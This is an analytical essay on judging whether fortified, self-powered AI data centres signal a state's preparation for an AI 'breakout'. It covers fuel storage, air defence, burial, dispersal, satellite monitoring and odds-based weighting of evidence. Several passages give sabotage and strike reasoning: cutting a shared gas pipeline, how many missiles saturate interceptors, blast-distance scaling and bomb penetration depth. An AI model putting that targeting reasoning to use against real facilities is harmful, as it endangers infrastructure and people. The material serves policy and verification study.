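A saboteur would find it hard to shut down a site by disabling its engines one at a time. Those at Frontier average about 4 MW, so wrecking one would remove less than 0.2% of the supply. Developers choose small engines partly because losing one matters little, whereas a single 400 MW turbine has no backup when it breaks down. But engines that share a pipeline will all stop if somebody cuts it. At Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, the state blocked the gas pipeline planned for a 2.45 GW plant, and Thomas now expects the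 campus to miss its 2027 opening. A bomb at the right valve could also cut off the gas to a finished site, though probably for less time.

An on-site plant also has control systems, which may offer hackers another way in. An outside company, VoltaGrid, will build and run the plant at Frontier, so the owner has to vet VoltaGrid's engineers and secure any connections they use for remote maintenance.

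A rival who believed a breakout was under way might be more willing to attack a private plant than a public grid. Blacking out the grid would cut off homes and hospitals, which gives the rival a strong reason to hold back, while wrecking a plant that supplies only the campus would hurt few other people. If the private plant were a reactor, the rival would have more reason to hold back, because damaging it could spread radiation over the neighbors and the attacking government would have to answer for it.

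Whitney warns that a campus running only on its own turbines has no backup if a unit fails. Spare engines largely deal with breakdowns, but they can't help if the gas supply stops. An owner who mainly wanted to withstand sabotage would therefore build a plant and keep the grid connection, so that an attacker would have to disable both.

### How long the fuel lasts

How much protection a plant gives in a crisis depends on how long it can run without deliveries. At full power the example campus uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. For a site that draws $P$ kilowatts and burns $f$ liters of fuel per kilowatt-hour, the fuel needed for $d$ days is

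$$F = 24\,P\,f\,d.$$

A diesel generator burns roughly 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour. The campus draws a million kilowatts, so running it on diesel would take about 6 million liters a day.

To generate the same electricity from gas, the campus would need 6 million cubic meters a day, a thousand times the volume of the diesel. This assumes that a cubic meter of gas holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat and that the engines turn 40 percent of it into electricity. Nobody stores that much gas beside a data center in gaseous form. If the pipeline were cut, the gas left in it might last an hour. To keep running for longer on stored gas, the owner would have to chill it to a liquid, which takes up about a six-hundredth of the space.

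| Running time at full power | Diesel | Liquefied gas |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 12 million liters, or one tank 32 meters across and 15 meters high | 20,000 cubic meters, or an eighth of a large import-terminal tank |
| Thirty days | 180 million liters, or 15 of those tanks | 300,000 cubic meters, or about two import-terminal tanks |
| Six months | 1.1 billion liters, or about 90 of those tanks | 1.8 million cubic meters, or more than 11 import-terminal tanks |

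An analyst could easily overlook two days' supply of diesel in a satellite photograph, because the owner would probably spread it among some 330 generators of 3 MW each rather than use one big tank. Each generator would have 36,000 liters beneath it, roughly the volume of a small shipping container. A thirty-day supply would be harder to miss, since fifteen large tanks, spaced a tank's width apart, would cover about 6 hectares and look like an oil depot.

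Even thirty days is short compared with the months or years that most projections allow for an intelligence recursion, and no sensible owner would put 90 tanks beside a data center. If the owner shut down most of the chips and ran at a tenth of full power, two days' diesel would last twenty days, but research would slow badly. A fuel store is therefore most useful for getting through a short crisis or a pipeline repair. A large reactor, by contrast, typically runs for about 18 months between refuelings.

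An ordinary owner might still want a month of diesel. If diesel costs a dollar a liter, going from two days' supply to thirty means buying another $168 million of fuel, and interest, tanks and upkeep might come to $20 million a year. A day without power costs the campus about $30 million in revenue, or $24 million after subtracting the diesel it would have burned. The extra 28 days of fuel could therefore save $672 million in one very long outage, which makes the fuel worth buying if the owner expects such an outage more than about once in 34 years. Most owners in peacetime would not expect that, though one with a single pipeline and harsh winters might. An owner with a hostile neighbor has a better reason to store the fuel, and the redesign of the Emirati campus was likely to include backup power.

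Batteries provide less protection than they appear to. Thomas describes a planned campus in Utah with 1.1 gigawatt-hours of storage. That much storage would run the example campus for 66 minutes. Developers buy batteries because the chips' power demand during training jumps and falls faster than a gas engine can follow, and a battery responds within milliseconds.

### Which features carry information

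Thomas, Whitney, Haubert and IFP all attribute the use of on-site power to speed, cost or regulation. IFP does so even though it treats AI as a matter of national security, and it recommends behind-the-meter plants as the most viable way to build 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. None of them interprets a private plant as a sign that its owner expects sabotage.

A rival may still dislike the speed, since a campus that opens three years early can start training large models that much sooner. This concern is about the owner's ambitions, and it applies equally to an unprotected campus.

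Gas engines, turbines on trailers and batteries all help a campus open sooner, so every builder wants them and they show almost nothing about what the owner fears. The analyst should look for features that delay the opening, or that add cost without speeding it up.

This reasoning depends on the country. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that almost 90 percent of the world's on-site gas projects for data centers are in the United States. Where a state utility can connect a large campus within months, grid delays don't explain why an owner would build a private plant, so the owner must have some other motive.

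Stored fuel is the most informative feature, partly because American developers are moving away from it. Project Jupiter's developers replaced their planned gas turbines and diesel generators with fuel cells, in part because local people objected. At Abilene, the developer described its gas turbines as backup power in place of diesel generators, according to Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale*. Both designs pollute less, but they leave the site with little or no fuel if the pipeline fails. Training sites can accept that risk more easily than sites serving customers, because a training run can resume from a saved copy. A month's supply of diesel at a training campus would therefore be unusual enough to need an explanation.

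The lack of a grid connection is weaker evidence of preparation for a breakout than it seems, because it may be temporary. Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas, will operate without a grid connection for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect the plant to its network. The company's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will also start on its own power, but it is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Thomas expects it to connect eventually. Whitney thinks most off-grid campuses will eventually apply for a connection, for reliability or cheaper power. Analysts should therefore watch what the owner does when a connection becomes available.

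Giving up a working grid connection is harder to explain, because permanent disconnection does little to protect the site. If trouble on the grid threatened the campus, the owner could open a circuit breaker and run on the engines until it passed. Permanent disconnection does prevent the grid operator from seeing how much power the campus draws and from switching it off. A 2025 Texas law lets ERCOT disconnect large customers when the grid is under strain, and some owners would pay to avoid that. Others may resent paying for 85 percent of a supply they don't use. If neither reason fits, the owner may want to hide its power use or put the site beyond its own government's reach, and a rival should take either possibility more seriously than the plant itself.

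The analyst should also look for duplicated supply, such as a second pipeline from a different gas field or engines that can burn diesel as well as gas. These would help the campus survive sabotage but are of little use to a developer in a hurry. New Mexico's decision shows that getting even one pipeline approved can be difficult. The owner may still have a commercial reason for a second pipeline, such as making two gas suppliers compete on price, so the analyst should check whether it adds capacity for expansion or only duplicates the first. Gas pipelines normally run underground, so the analyst can infer nothing from a buried one. Buried engines or fuel tanks are more informative, because digging holes for them would slow the project down.

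Owners' silence about their power supply also shows very little. As part of its audit, ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 data center projects for permission to publish their individual energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. In early December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that only six projects were willing. An ERCOT official thought that concern about revealing exact locations might be part of the reason. Yet 95 percent of the projects had answered the state's confidential survey, which suggests that most owners will share this information with an authority but don't want it published.

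The plants are hard to hide in a country that publishes air permits, which often list the model and capacity of each turbine. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview used permits and satellite images to connect a 7.5 GW plant in Texas with Amazon data centers before the company confirmed it. A large fuel store would also be conspicuous, even before it was full. Delivering 180 million liters of diesel would take 6,000 road tankers carrying 30,000 liters each, or two months at 100 tankers a day.

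## Air defense, blast protection, burial and dispersal

A drone that hits the cooling plant can disable even a site that generates its own power. Anti-strike protection, which keeps a site working under physical attack, ranges from nets over the roof to halls inside mountains. Until 2026, few owners gave much thought to air attack. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites a security consultant who said missiles had not been a priority because owners worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives. Two wars have since given owners an ordinary reason to consider air attack.

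### The attacks of 2026

After Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March, a second site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). By September, Amazon had run out of ways to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, and it was still replacing equipment in the UAE. Most customers had resumed work by restoring copies in other regions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

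In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, within four days. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that the sites at Sasovo and near Vladimir stopped working completely, while one in the Kaluga region lost part of its equipment. Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets in Ukraine.

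Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because the machines use American chips that Russia can't easily replace. But UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* reports that Yandex later claimed all three supercomputers were undamaged and had been moved to new sites. If that is true, the drones closed the buildings without destroying the most valuable equipment inside.

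Nobody has suggested that either campaign was meant to stop a breakout. An owner may need to protect a data center mainly because of what is nearby. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* points out that the data center in Sasovo stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defense industry, so it isn't certain that Ukraine was aiming at the data center. Reuters places Stargate UAE near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

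### What is changing in the UAE

Reuters' report of a redesign of the 5-gigawatt Emirati campus relies on six anonymous sources, who did not all describe the same changes. Four said the campus would probably become a network of sites. Three mentioned interceptors and jamming equipment, and one mentioned blast-resistant concrete. Two people described a plan to use mountains for facilities holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 confirmed none of this and said work was progressing as planned.

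Reports from late October left the matter open. EnterpriseAM wrote that the revised plan was not final, and The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described everything beyond the first phase as still only planned. According to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company said that work on Stargate UAE had never stopped and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished.

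That first phase is the part that most resembles the example campus, and Reuters' sources expect it to go ahead with only some modifications to protect it from air attack. If they are right, the largest cluster will stay above ground near an air base, while the halls inside mountains will hold military data. An analyst who read only that the UAE might put AI data centers inside mountains could easily conclude that it was burying its most powerful training site.

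The threat is also current. In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 potential corporate targets, including G42. In October, one of their former commanders warned that data centers across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

### From drones to penetrating bombs

Protection that stops one weapon may be useless against another, so a planner has to decide which weapons to defend against. The table lists weapons roughly from easiest to hardest to stop, and the grades are rough judgments.

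| Weapon | What can stop it | What a major power loses if the protection works |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones launched nearby | Jamming, nets, alert guards | A physical attack that it could deny |
| Long-range drones with about 50 kg of explosive | Guns, cheap interceptors, jamming, screens above the roof | Very little, because it has better weapons |
| Cruise missiles with about 450 kg of explosive | Low-level radar, fighter aircraft and missile interceptors, with thick concrete as a partial help | The option of a small strike |
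| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | Advanced interceptors against some of them, or solid cover overhead | Most remaining strikes on the chips |
| Heavy penetrating bombs | Great depth in hard rock | The last conventional way to destroy the chips |

Protection against drones is cheap. An investor quoted in TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* puts shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections at 5 to 10 percent of a site's cost, compared with a loss of 87 percent if a strike succeeds. Over ten years, and assuming the protection always works, it is worth the money if the owner would otherwise expect a successful strike more than about once in 90 to 170 years. It is clearly worth buying in Russia and the Gulf, and might be for a cautious owner elsewhere. Brookings doubts that even expensive hardening can reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap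 drones. That gives owners a reason to add more protection or spread out their facilities, and neither response suggests preparation for a breakout.

Jamming and nets make it much harder for a rival superpower to attack a site with small drones and then deny it. Without these defenses, its agents could launch the drones from a truck nearby, as Ukrainian agents did against Russian bomber bases in June 2025. But terrorists could use the same method, so no owner can reasonably forgo the defenses to please a rival.

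Against cruise missiles, blast walls that an owner built to stop drones provide less protection. Two explosions produce about the same peak pressure at distances that grow with the cube root of the weight of explosive $W$:

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \left(\frac{W_2}{W_1}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If a transformer behind a wall can survive a 50-kilogram drone warhead going off 10 meters away, it can survive a 450-kilogram missile warhead at about 21 meters. The wall would help against a near miss, but a modern cruise missile usually lands within a few meters of its aim point.

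Interceptors make more difference. Suppose that stopping work at the example campus takes $h$ hits on its power and cooling equipment, and that the defenses stop each incoming missile with chance $k$. On average the attacker has to fire

$$n = \frac{h}{1-k}$$

missiles. If five hits are enough, an attacker needs 5 missiles against an undefended campus and 50 against defenses that stop nine in ten. If the site has only 40 interceptors and fires one at each missile, 41 missiles are enough, because four of the first 40 get through and nothing can stop the last. At roughly $2 million a missile, a major power can afford either number. The political difference is greater, because a government that detects 50 missiles coming towards it may think a general war has begun.

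Protection against a regional enemy starts to restrict a superpower when it includes missile interceptors. Iran has fired missiles as well as drones at its Gulf neighbors, so an Emirati owner has good reason to want defenses against both, and those defenses would also stop some American or Chinese missiles. The site would still be vulnerable to a superpower's hypersonic missiles, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider unstoppable at present. A state with enough of them could stop the work with a few hits.

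The depth of a facility is a clearer sign of which enemy its owner expects. Ten meters of solid rock would probably stop any conventional weapon Iran has. The heaviest American penetrating bomb, at about 13.6 tonnes, can reach some 60 meters underground according to published estimates, or less in hard rock. An owner who digs much deeper than ten meters, as Iran did for its Fordow enrichment plant, is probably planning for an enemy with such a bomb, unless the facility is in an old mine that was already that deep.

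How deep a site must be before only nuclear weapons can destroy it can depend on which country is attacking. Only a large bomber can carry the American bunker-busting bomb, and it has to fly close to the target. China has no known way to do this against a site in Iowa, so even fairly shallow cover there might leave it able to destroy the chips only with nuclear weapons. A Chinese site would have to be far deeper to limit the United States in the same way. American planners therefore can't assume that Beijing will see shallow cover as harmless.

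Even very deep burial protects the chips better than it protects the training run. A gigawatt of heat has to reach the surface, and a rival can attack the cooling towers, the power plant or the tunnel entrances. Such an attack could interrupt training for weeks or months, but the owner would keep the chips and could start again.

### What burial would cost

Estimates of the cost of burial differ widely, largely because they measure different things. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that a new underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. His price excludes energy, cooling and servers, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center. In Russia, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the consultancy iKS-Consulting estimates that going underground adds 30 to 40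 percent to the cost of a site of the same capacity. An independent expert quoted in the magazine expects such sites to draw only 5 to 10 megawatts each.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a total cost of several hundred billion dollars, including chips, but don't give a separate figure for burial. Their estimate that construction could take three to five times as long as usual is more useful.

Applying the small-site prices to the example campus requires some assumptions. If the campus needs 4 million square feet of floor, that space would cost $8 billion underground and $4 billion above ground at Hall's prices, so burial would add $4 billion. If a third of the campus's $30 billion price is for buildings, power and cooling, the Russian percentages give a similar extra cost of $3 billion to $4 billion. Both estimates are far below the $30 billion that burial would add if it doubled the price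 of the whole campus.

But a gigawatt site would be a hundred times larger than the biggest of the expected Russian sites, and some problems get harder with size. To carry away heat at a rate $P$ with water that warms by $\Delta T$, the site needs a flow of

$$\dot m = \frac{P}{c\,\Delta T},$$

where $c$ is about 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree. For a gigawatt and a rise of 10 degrees Celsius, that is about 24 tonnes of water every second, which pumps would have to move through tunnels and up to the surface. A 10-megawatt bunker needs 240 kilograms a second, which ordinary pipes can carry. The builders would also have to dig out roughly 4 million cubic meters of rock for halls about 10 meters high. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an owner who later wanted ten times as many chips would find a buried site prohibitively difficult to expand.

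Delay would probably cost more than the digging. Hall expects an underground facility to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. If the example campus would take two years above ground and burial took three to five times as long, it would open four to eight years late. The owner would lose $40 billion to $80 billion in revenue, at $10 billion a year, and rivals would have trained several generations of models in the meantime. Nobody is known to have built a gigawatt site underground, so both schedules are guesses. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably closer to right about the time at that scale, but the bunker prices show that the concrete may be affordable.

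Delay changes whether burial passes the marginal test. If burial added only $4 billion, or $400 million a year over ten years, it would pay for an owner who expected to lose the campus and its business, together worth $90 billion, more than once in 225 years. A four-year delay raises the cost to $4.4 billion a year and the break-even rate to about one loss in 20 years. An Emirati owner might reasonably fear an attack that often, but an owner in Iowa would need another reason to bury the campus.

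Reusing existing space can cost less than building above ground. The cheapest facility Hall's firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. It would hold little more than 1 percent of the example campus. Larger existing spaces may offer less protection than they seem to. The governor of Russia's Kemerovo region has proposed putting data centers in old coal pits about 300 meters deep, where groundwater could reduce cooling costs. The sides of an open pit offer some shelter, but a missile can still enter from above.

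### Spreading out

Dispersal works well for data. Russian strikes put many data centers in Kyiv out of action, but Ukraine's government services kept running from copies elsewhere, including in foreign clouds and underground sites, according to UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*. A computer scientist told Jones that storing copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. An AI developer can protect its weights this way but not its chips, which can't be copied.

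Spreading the chips over several sites costs more. The National notes that each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and that large training runs work best when the chips sit close together. A company serving customers can accept these drawbacks fairly easily, since customer queries can be divided among the sites. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, and a network of sites would suit that purpose.

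Dispersal can be a bigger obstacle than concrete to a rival that wants to stop the work. If five equally defended sites replace one, the rival needs five times as many missiles to stop everything. It also has to escalate further. In the sample escalation ladder by Hendrycks and colleagues, striking a data center is one step, while a large-scale attack on many of them belongs with wider hostilities at the top. Dispersal can therefore remove the option of a limited strike even if every building remains easy to destroy.

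Dispersal does much less to limit a rival's ability to stop a dangerous project if the sites can't train a model together, because the rival can then hit only the site with that project. Distant sites with slow links look like they are meant to serve customers or insure against a hostile neighbor. Fast private lines between them are more worrying because they suggest that the owner wants to keep a large training run going after losing a site. They aren't proof, since a cloud company may have its own uses for such lines.

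### Protection that alarms a rival less

An owner whose neighbor has fired on data centers is unlikely to accept a ban on fortification but can still choose protection that leaves a superpower some options.

A government can start by naming the enemy and the weapons it expects, and then buy enough protection against those. Russia's Digital Development Ministry took a step in this direction in October, when it recommended sorting data centers into three categories. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* describes the top category as sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The second covers regionally or economically important systems that could be out for four hours or more, and the third covers corporate sites whose loss would not affect the wider state. The ministry prefers underground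 sites and bunkers for the first category and accepts ordinary surface buildings for the third, according to *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026). It also considers the distance to the border and to likely targets such as airfields.

The ministry wrote these rules to protect Russia and probably wasn't trying to reassure foreigners, but an analyst can still compare a site against them. A pause in training interrupts no public service, so a site used only for training should fall into the lowest category. If the government buried such a site, it would be departing from its own rule. It could call the site strategic, but it would then have to explain what state function depended on it.

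A site's distance from likely attackers also helps test whether it is being buried for protection. The telecoms company Rostelecom is discussing an underground data center with Norilsk Nickel, a mining company. If they build it at Norilsk, which is in the Arctic and more than 3,000 kilometers from Ukraine, fear of drones would explain little of the choice to go underground. Inc. Russia's experts suggest the more ordinary attraction is that the mining company has its own power supply and knows how to work underground.

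The owner can also choose the shallowest cover that stops the named enemy's weapons. Builders can put up a hall in a trench and cover its roof with concrete and earth, which is usually quicker than tunneling into a mountain. In the Gulf, this could stop drones and many missiles while leaving the chips within reach of an American penetrating bomb. Keeping the cooling towers on the surface, with defenses sized for an Iranian attack, would also let a superpower interrupt the work without destroying the site. The owner would lose little, since it could hardly bury the towers anyway.

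Military data halls need separate treatment because they have a strong claim to deep protection in wartime and can be small. A 10-megawatt hall would have about 1 percent of the example campus's computing power, so a training run that took the campus 100 days would take the hall about 27 years. The hall could still run many copies of a finished model, so a rival won't find it entirely harmless, but will accept it much more easily than a buried gigawatt campus.

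If an owner put the military hall and the training hall inside the same mountain, outsiders could not tell which one the rock was there to protect. The commercial site would also become a more likely target. Brookings notes that Iranian state media justified the attack on Amazon's Bahrain facility by claiming that the facility supported American military and intelligence operations. An owner who moves military work to a separate site removes that excuse, and may then need less protection for the training chips, which worry its rivals most.

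## Judging a rival's site from outside

An analyst who spots missile interceptors beside a rival's data center can't trust the owner to say what they are for. The owner may fear thieves, fear war or be planning a breakout. The analyst first lists everything outsiders can observe about the site, then asks how likely each sign would be under each explanation. The analyst must count signs that share a cause together, because counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. The analyst then states a probability of a breakout and names the observations that would change it.

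An owner with a hostile neighbor may also be planning a breakout. Good evidence of a hostile neighbor therefore doesn't rule out a breakout plan, and shows only that the protection would make sense without one.

### What outsiders can observe

The list can now draw on public sources as well as spies. In November 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, launched a public database of 13 large American sites. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

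Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers find and measure a site. They look in satellite images for cooling equipment outside a large building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that sets AI data centers apart from warehouses and factories. They count the cooling units and the fans on each one to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its chips can use. They expect the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. They have made bigger mistakes, as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they took one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

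American permits add details of the generators, and some include blueprints. Where officials publish less, the analyst has to rely more on images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* does this for a campus in Inner Mongolia. The researchers concluded that the first building was running by June 2025 because colored smears appeared over its cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. In May 2026 they judged a second building open, partly because cars were parked in front. They estimated that the campus's chips had 170 megawatts of power available. To convert that into computing capacity, they had to assume which Huawei chips the buildings held, and they arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An analyst can therefore trust the opening dates most, the power figure less, and the computing capacity least.

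Purchase records can fill some of these gaps. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan gave the chip model, number and intended use, none of which a satellite could have shown.

Electricity records can point to an unannounced site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, notes that governments can share this data more readily than most intelligence. But other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also draw heavy, steady power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) mentions 137 American mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

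### Checking what owners claim

Owners' announcements belong on the list too, once analysts have checked them against the photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* makes this comparison for a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the UAE. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and part of the building still had no steel in August. Khazna had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

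Khazna's false announcement exaggerated its progress, as a company might to impress customers. A state planning a breakout would have more reason to understate it. The analyst should therefore note whether a false claim overstates or understates progress.

Even when a company understates what it has built, the reason may be mundane. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI was probably in a hurry, since a year's delay is expensive, but a foreign analyst might have suspected a secret expansion. After local people complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an October image shows 12.

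### What the photographs leave out

Satellite images track a site's construction well, but once the site opens, little changes on the outside. Thermal cameras may help show whether the machines are running, but they won't show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing research on the next model.

DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips at its new site for inference, which means running finished models, and has no current plans to train models on them. An inference site could still support an intelligence recursion, because the AI researchers in one would also be finished models. An analyst therefore needs to know who is using the models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a state breaking an agreement could delay the visible effects by using its AI inside one organization, for instance on AI research.

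Outsiders may not know whose models a site runs. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI says these arrangements are often secret. An analyst could measure a cloud company's campus accurately and still attribute it to the wrong developer.

### Sites that nobody has announced

A site's absence from a public database is weak evidence that someone is hiding it. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary sites that its researchers haven't catalogued.

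A large site would be difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the size of the example campus, though they can't rule out hidden sites of up to roughly 100 megawatts if a state tries hard to conceal them. Below 10 megawatts, a data center's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

The supply of chips limits what a state can hide. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave roughly a million unexplained. A hidden copy of the example campus would need several hundred thousand chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that even classified government programs have probably bought chips through channels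 that leave records.

A rival that builds underground or underwater still has to hide the construction. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that satellites would be most useful against an undersea site during construction and maintenance. They consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely hiding places than undersea ones. An analyst who detects digging still has to find out what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that some detection methods can't by themselves tell a data center from other underground construction.

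### What each kind of owner would do

The table gives the behavior to expect from each kind of owner. The entries are rough judgments, and a real owner may match different columns in different rows.

| What the analyst looks at | Owner who fears theft | Owner who fears war | Owner planning a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tightens security after a theft or on a published schedule | Starts building soon after an attack or threat, as neighbors do | Starts before an expected advance in its models, with no matching threat |
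| Existence of the site | Public, though security details are secret | Usually public, though the location may be secret | More likely to be secret or disguised |
| Measures that arrive together | Vetting, access controls and network isolation | Air defense, concrete, backup power and dispersal | Both sets, plus isolated building controls |
| Strength of protection | Enough to stop thieves and spies | Enough to stop a known enemy's weapons | Enough to stop a rival superpower |
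| Staff | Restricts those who handle weights or valuable ideas | Moves people out of danger | Withdraws leading researchers from public view across the company |
| Products | Keeps selling, with limits on copying | Keeps selling, perhaps from other regions | Keeps its best models for itself while training continues |
| A safe, private offer to discuss the site's purpose | Usually accepts | Usually accepts if the enemy won't learn the details | Delays or refuses |

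Timing is often the easiest indicator to check, because old satellite images are easier to get than new ones. An analyst can use them to find when digging began and compare that with the date of the threat. If the digging came first, the threat can't have prompted it, though the owner may have expected the threat.

Concealment should count as evidence of breakout preparation only when the owner hides the site itself. Many innocent owners don't disclose the address or guard positions. Hiding a gigawatt campus is much harder, so an owner would need a strong reason to try. A state at war might have one, but an owner who fears only theft would gain little, because a hacker can reach a connected site without knowing its location.

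A developer can reinforce its buildings and install interceptors without withdrawing from public view, so withdrawal is some evidence of preparation for a breakout, though not proof. A developer may also hold back a model that failed its safety tests or that competitors keep copying, and may tell researchers to stop publishing valuable ideas. The pattern is more worrying if the company keeps training larger models, gives no reason for withholding them, and also withdraws from public view staff whose work has little commercial value.

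### From signs to a probability

To combine the signs, it helps to work with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If $p_0$ is the probability of a breakout before the analyst considers the signs, and $p$ the probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{breakout})}{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{no breakout})}.$$

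The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 means the signs are three times more likely if the owner is planning a breakout than if it isn't.

Suppose the analyst starts at a probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and sees five signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 five times, or by 243. The odds become 243 to 19, a probability of about 93 percent.

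Now suppose that all five signs follow from a single decision by the owner to protect the site against missiles. That decision is three times as likely if the owner is preparing for a breakout, but once the owner has made it, the five signs will appear whatever the motive. The analyst should therefore multiply the odds by 3 only once, which makes them 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent.

An analyst can check how much each sign adds by asking whether it would be surprising given the signs already on the list. An owner who has bought interceptors will probably build blast walls too, so the walls add little evidence. If the owner's researchers stopped publishing, that would add more, because the interceptors give no reason to expect it.

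| Probability before the signs | Five signs, one cause | Five signs, two separate causes | Five independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 71% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 93% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 98% |

The starting probability is a guess, because there is no record of past AI breakouts to count, and the ratio of 3 is also a guess. An analyst should try several values for each and report the range of results. But treating five results of one decision as independent evidence can cause a larger error than a bad guess. At a ratio of 3 for each result, this mistake raises a starting probability of 1 percent to 71 percent.

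### One war, many measures

The Emirati redesign shows why the lower figure can be right. The plans combine dispersal, underground halls, air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and backup power. Reuters' sources said that officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing on its Gulf neighbors. The war explains all five features, so the analyst should count them as one sign. Treating them as five independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would give 93 percent.

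Even 14 percent is probably too high. A ratio of 3 makes sense only if innocent owners seldom protect a site this heavily. Suppose that in peacetime 10 percent of innocent owners and 30 percent of owners planning a breakout would do so. After a neighbor has attacked data centers in the country, those figures might be 80 and 90 percent. The ratio then drops to about 1.1, and the analyst's estimate comes to about 6 percent, barely above the starting point.

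The secrecy is also consistent with an owner who fears an attack. The plans for the campus became public in 2025, during a visit by President Trump, but its exact location was not publicly known. That is understandable for a site near an air base that Iran has attacked.

The UAE would also struggle to break out alone, because it depends on American chips and agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get them. An analyst in Beijing might worry more about what OpenAI does there as a partner in the project, but the Emirati government's choice of concrete is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans.

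After grouping the measures that the war explains, the analyst should look at the rest. Halls far deeper than Iran's weapons could reach would need another explanation, as would tunneling that began before the war, so these would count as separate signs.

### Arnold's two errors

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments will make such judgments well enough. In an essay for AI Frontiers, he argues that deterrence by sabotage depends on rivals seeing each other's progress, and that they will both overestimate and underestimate it. In his example of a false positive, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and the United States wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead and sabotages the project. China may then retaliate. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

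He gives four reasons to expect these errors. Governments watch chips, computing power and data centers, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less money and infrastructure than they expected. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow. The work may be spread across many companies and sites. And spying can raise tensions, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can also steal it.

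An analyst who accurately measures a campus by satellite learns how much computing power the owner has, but not how well the owner uses it. Remote observation is therefore better at detecting a huge project than a smaller one that uses its computing power well.

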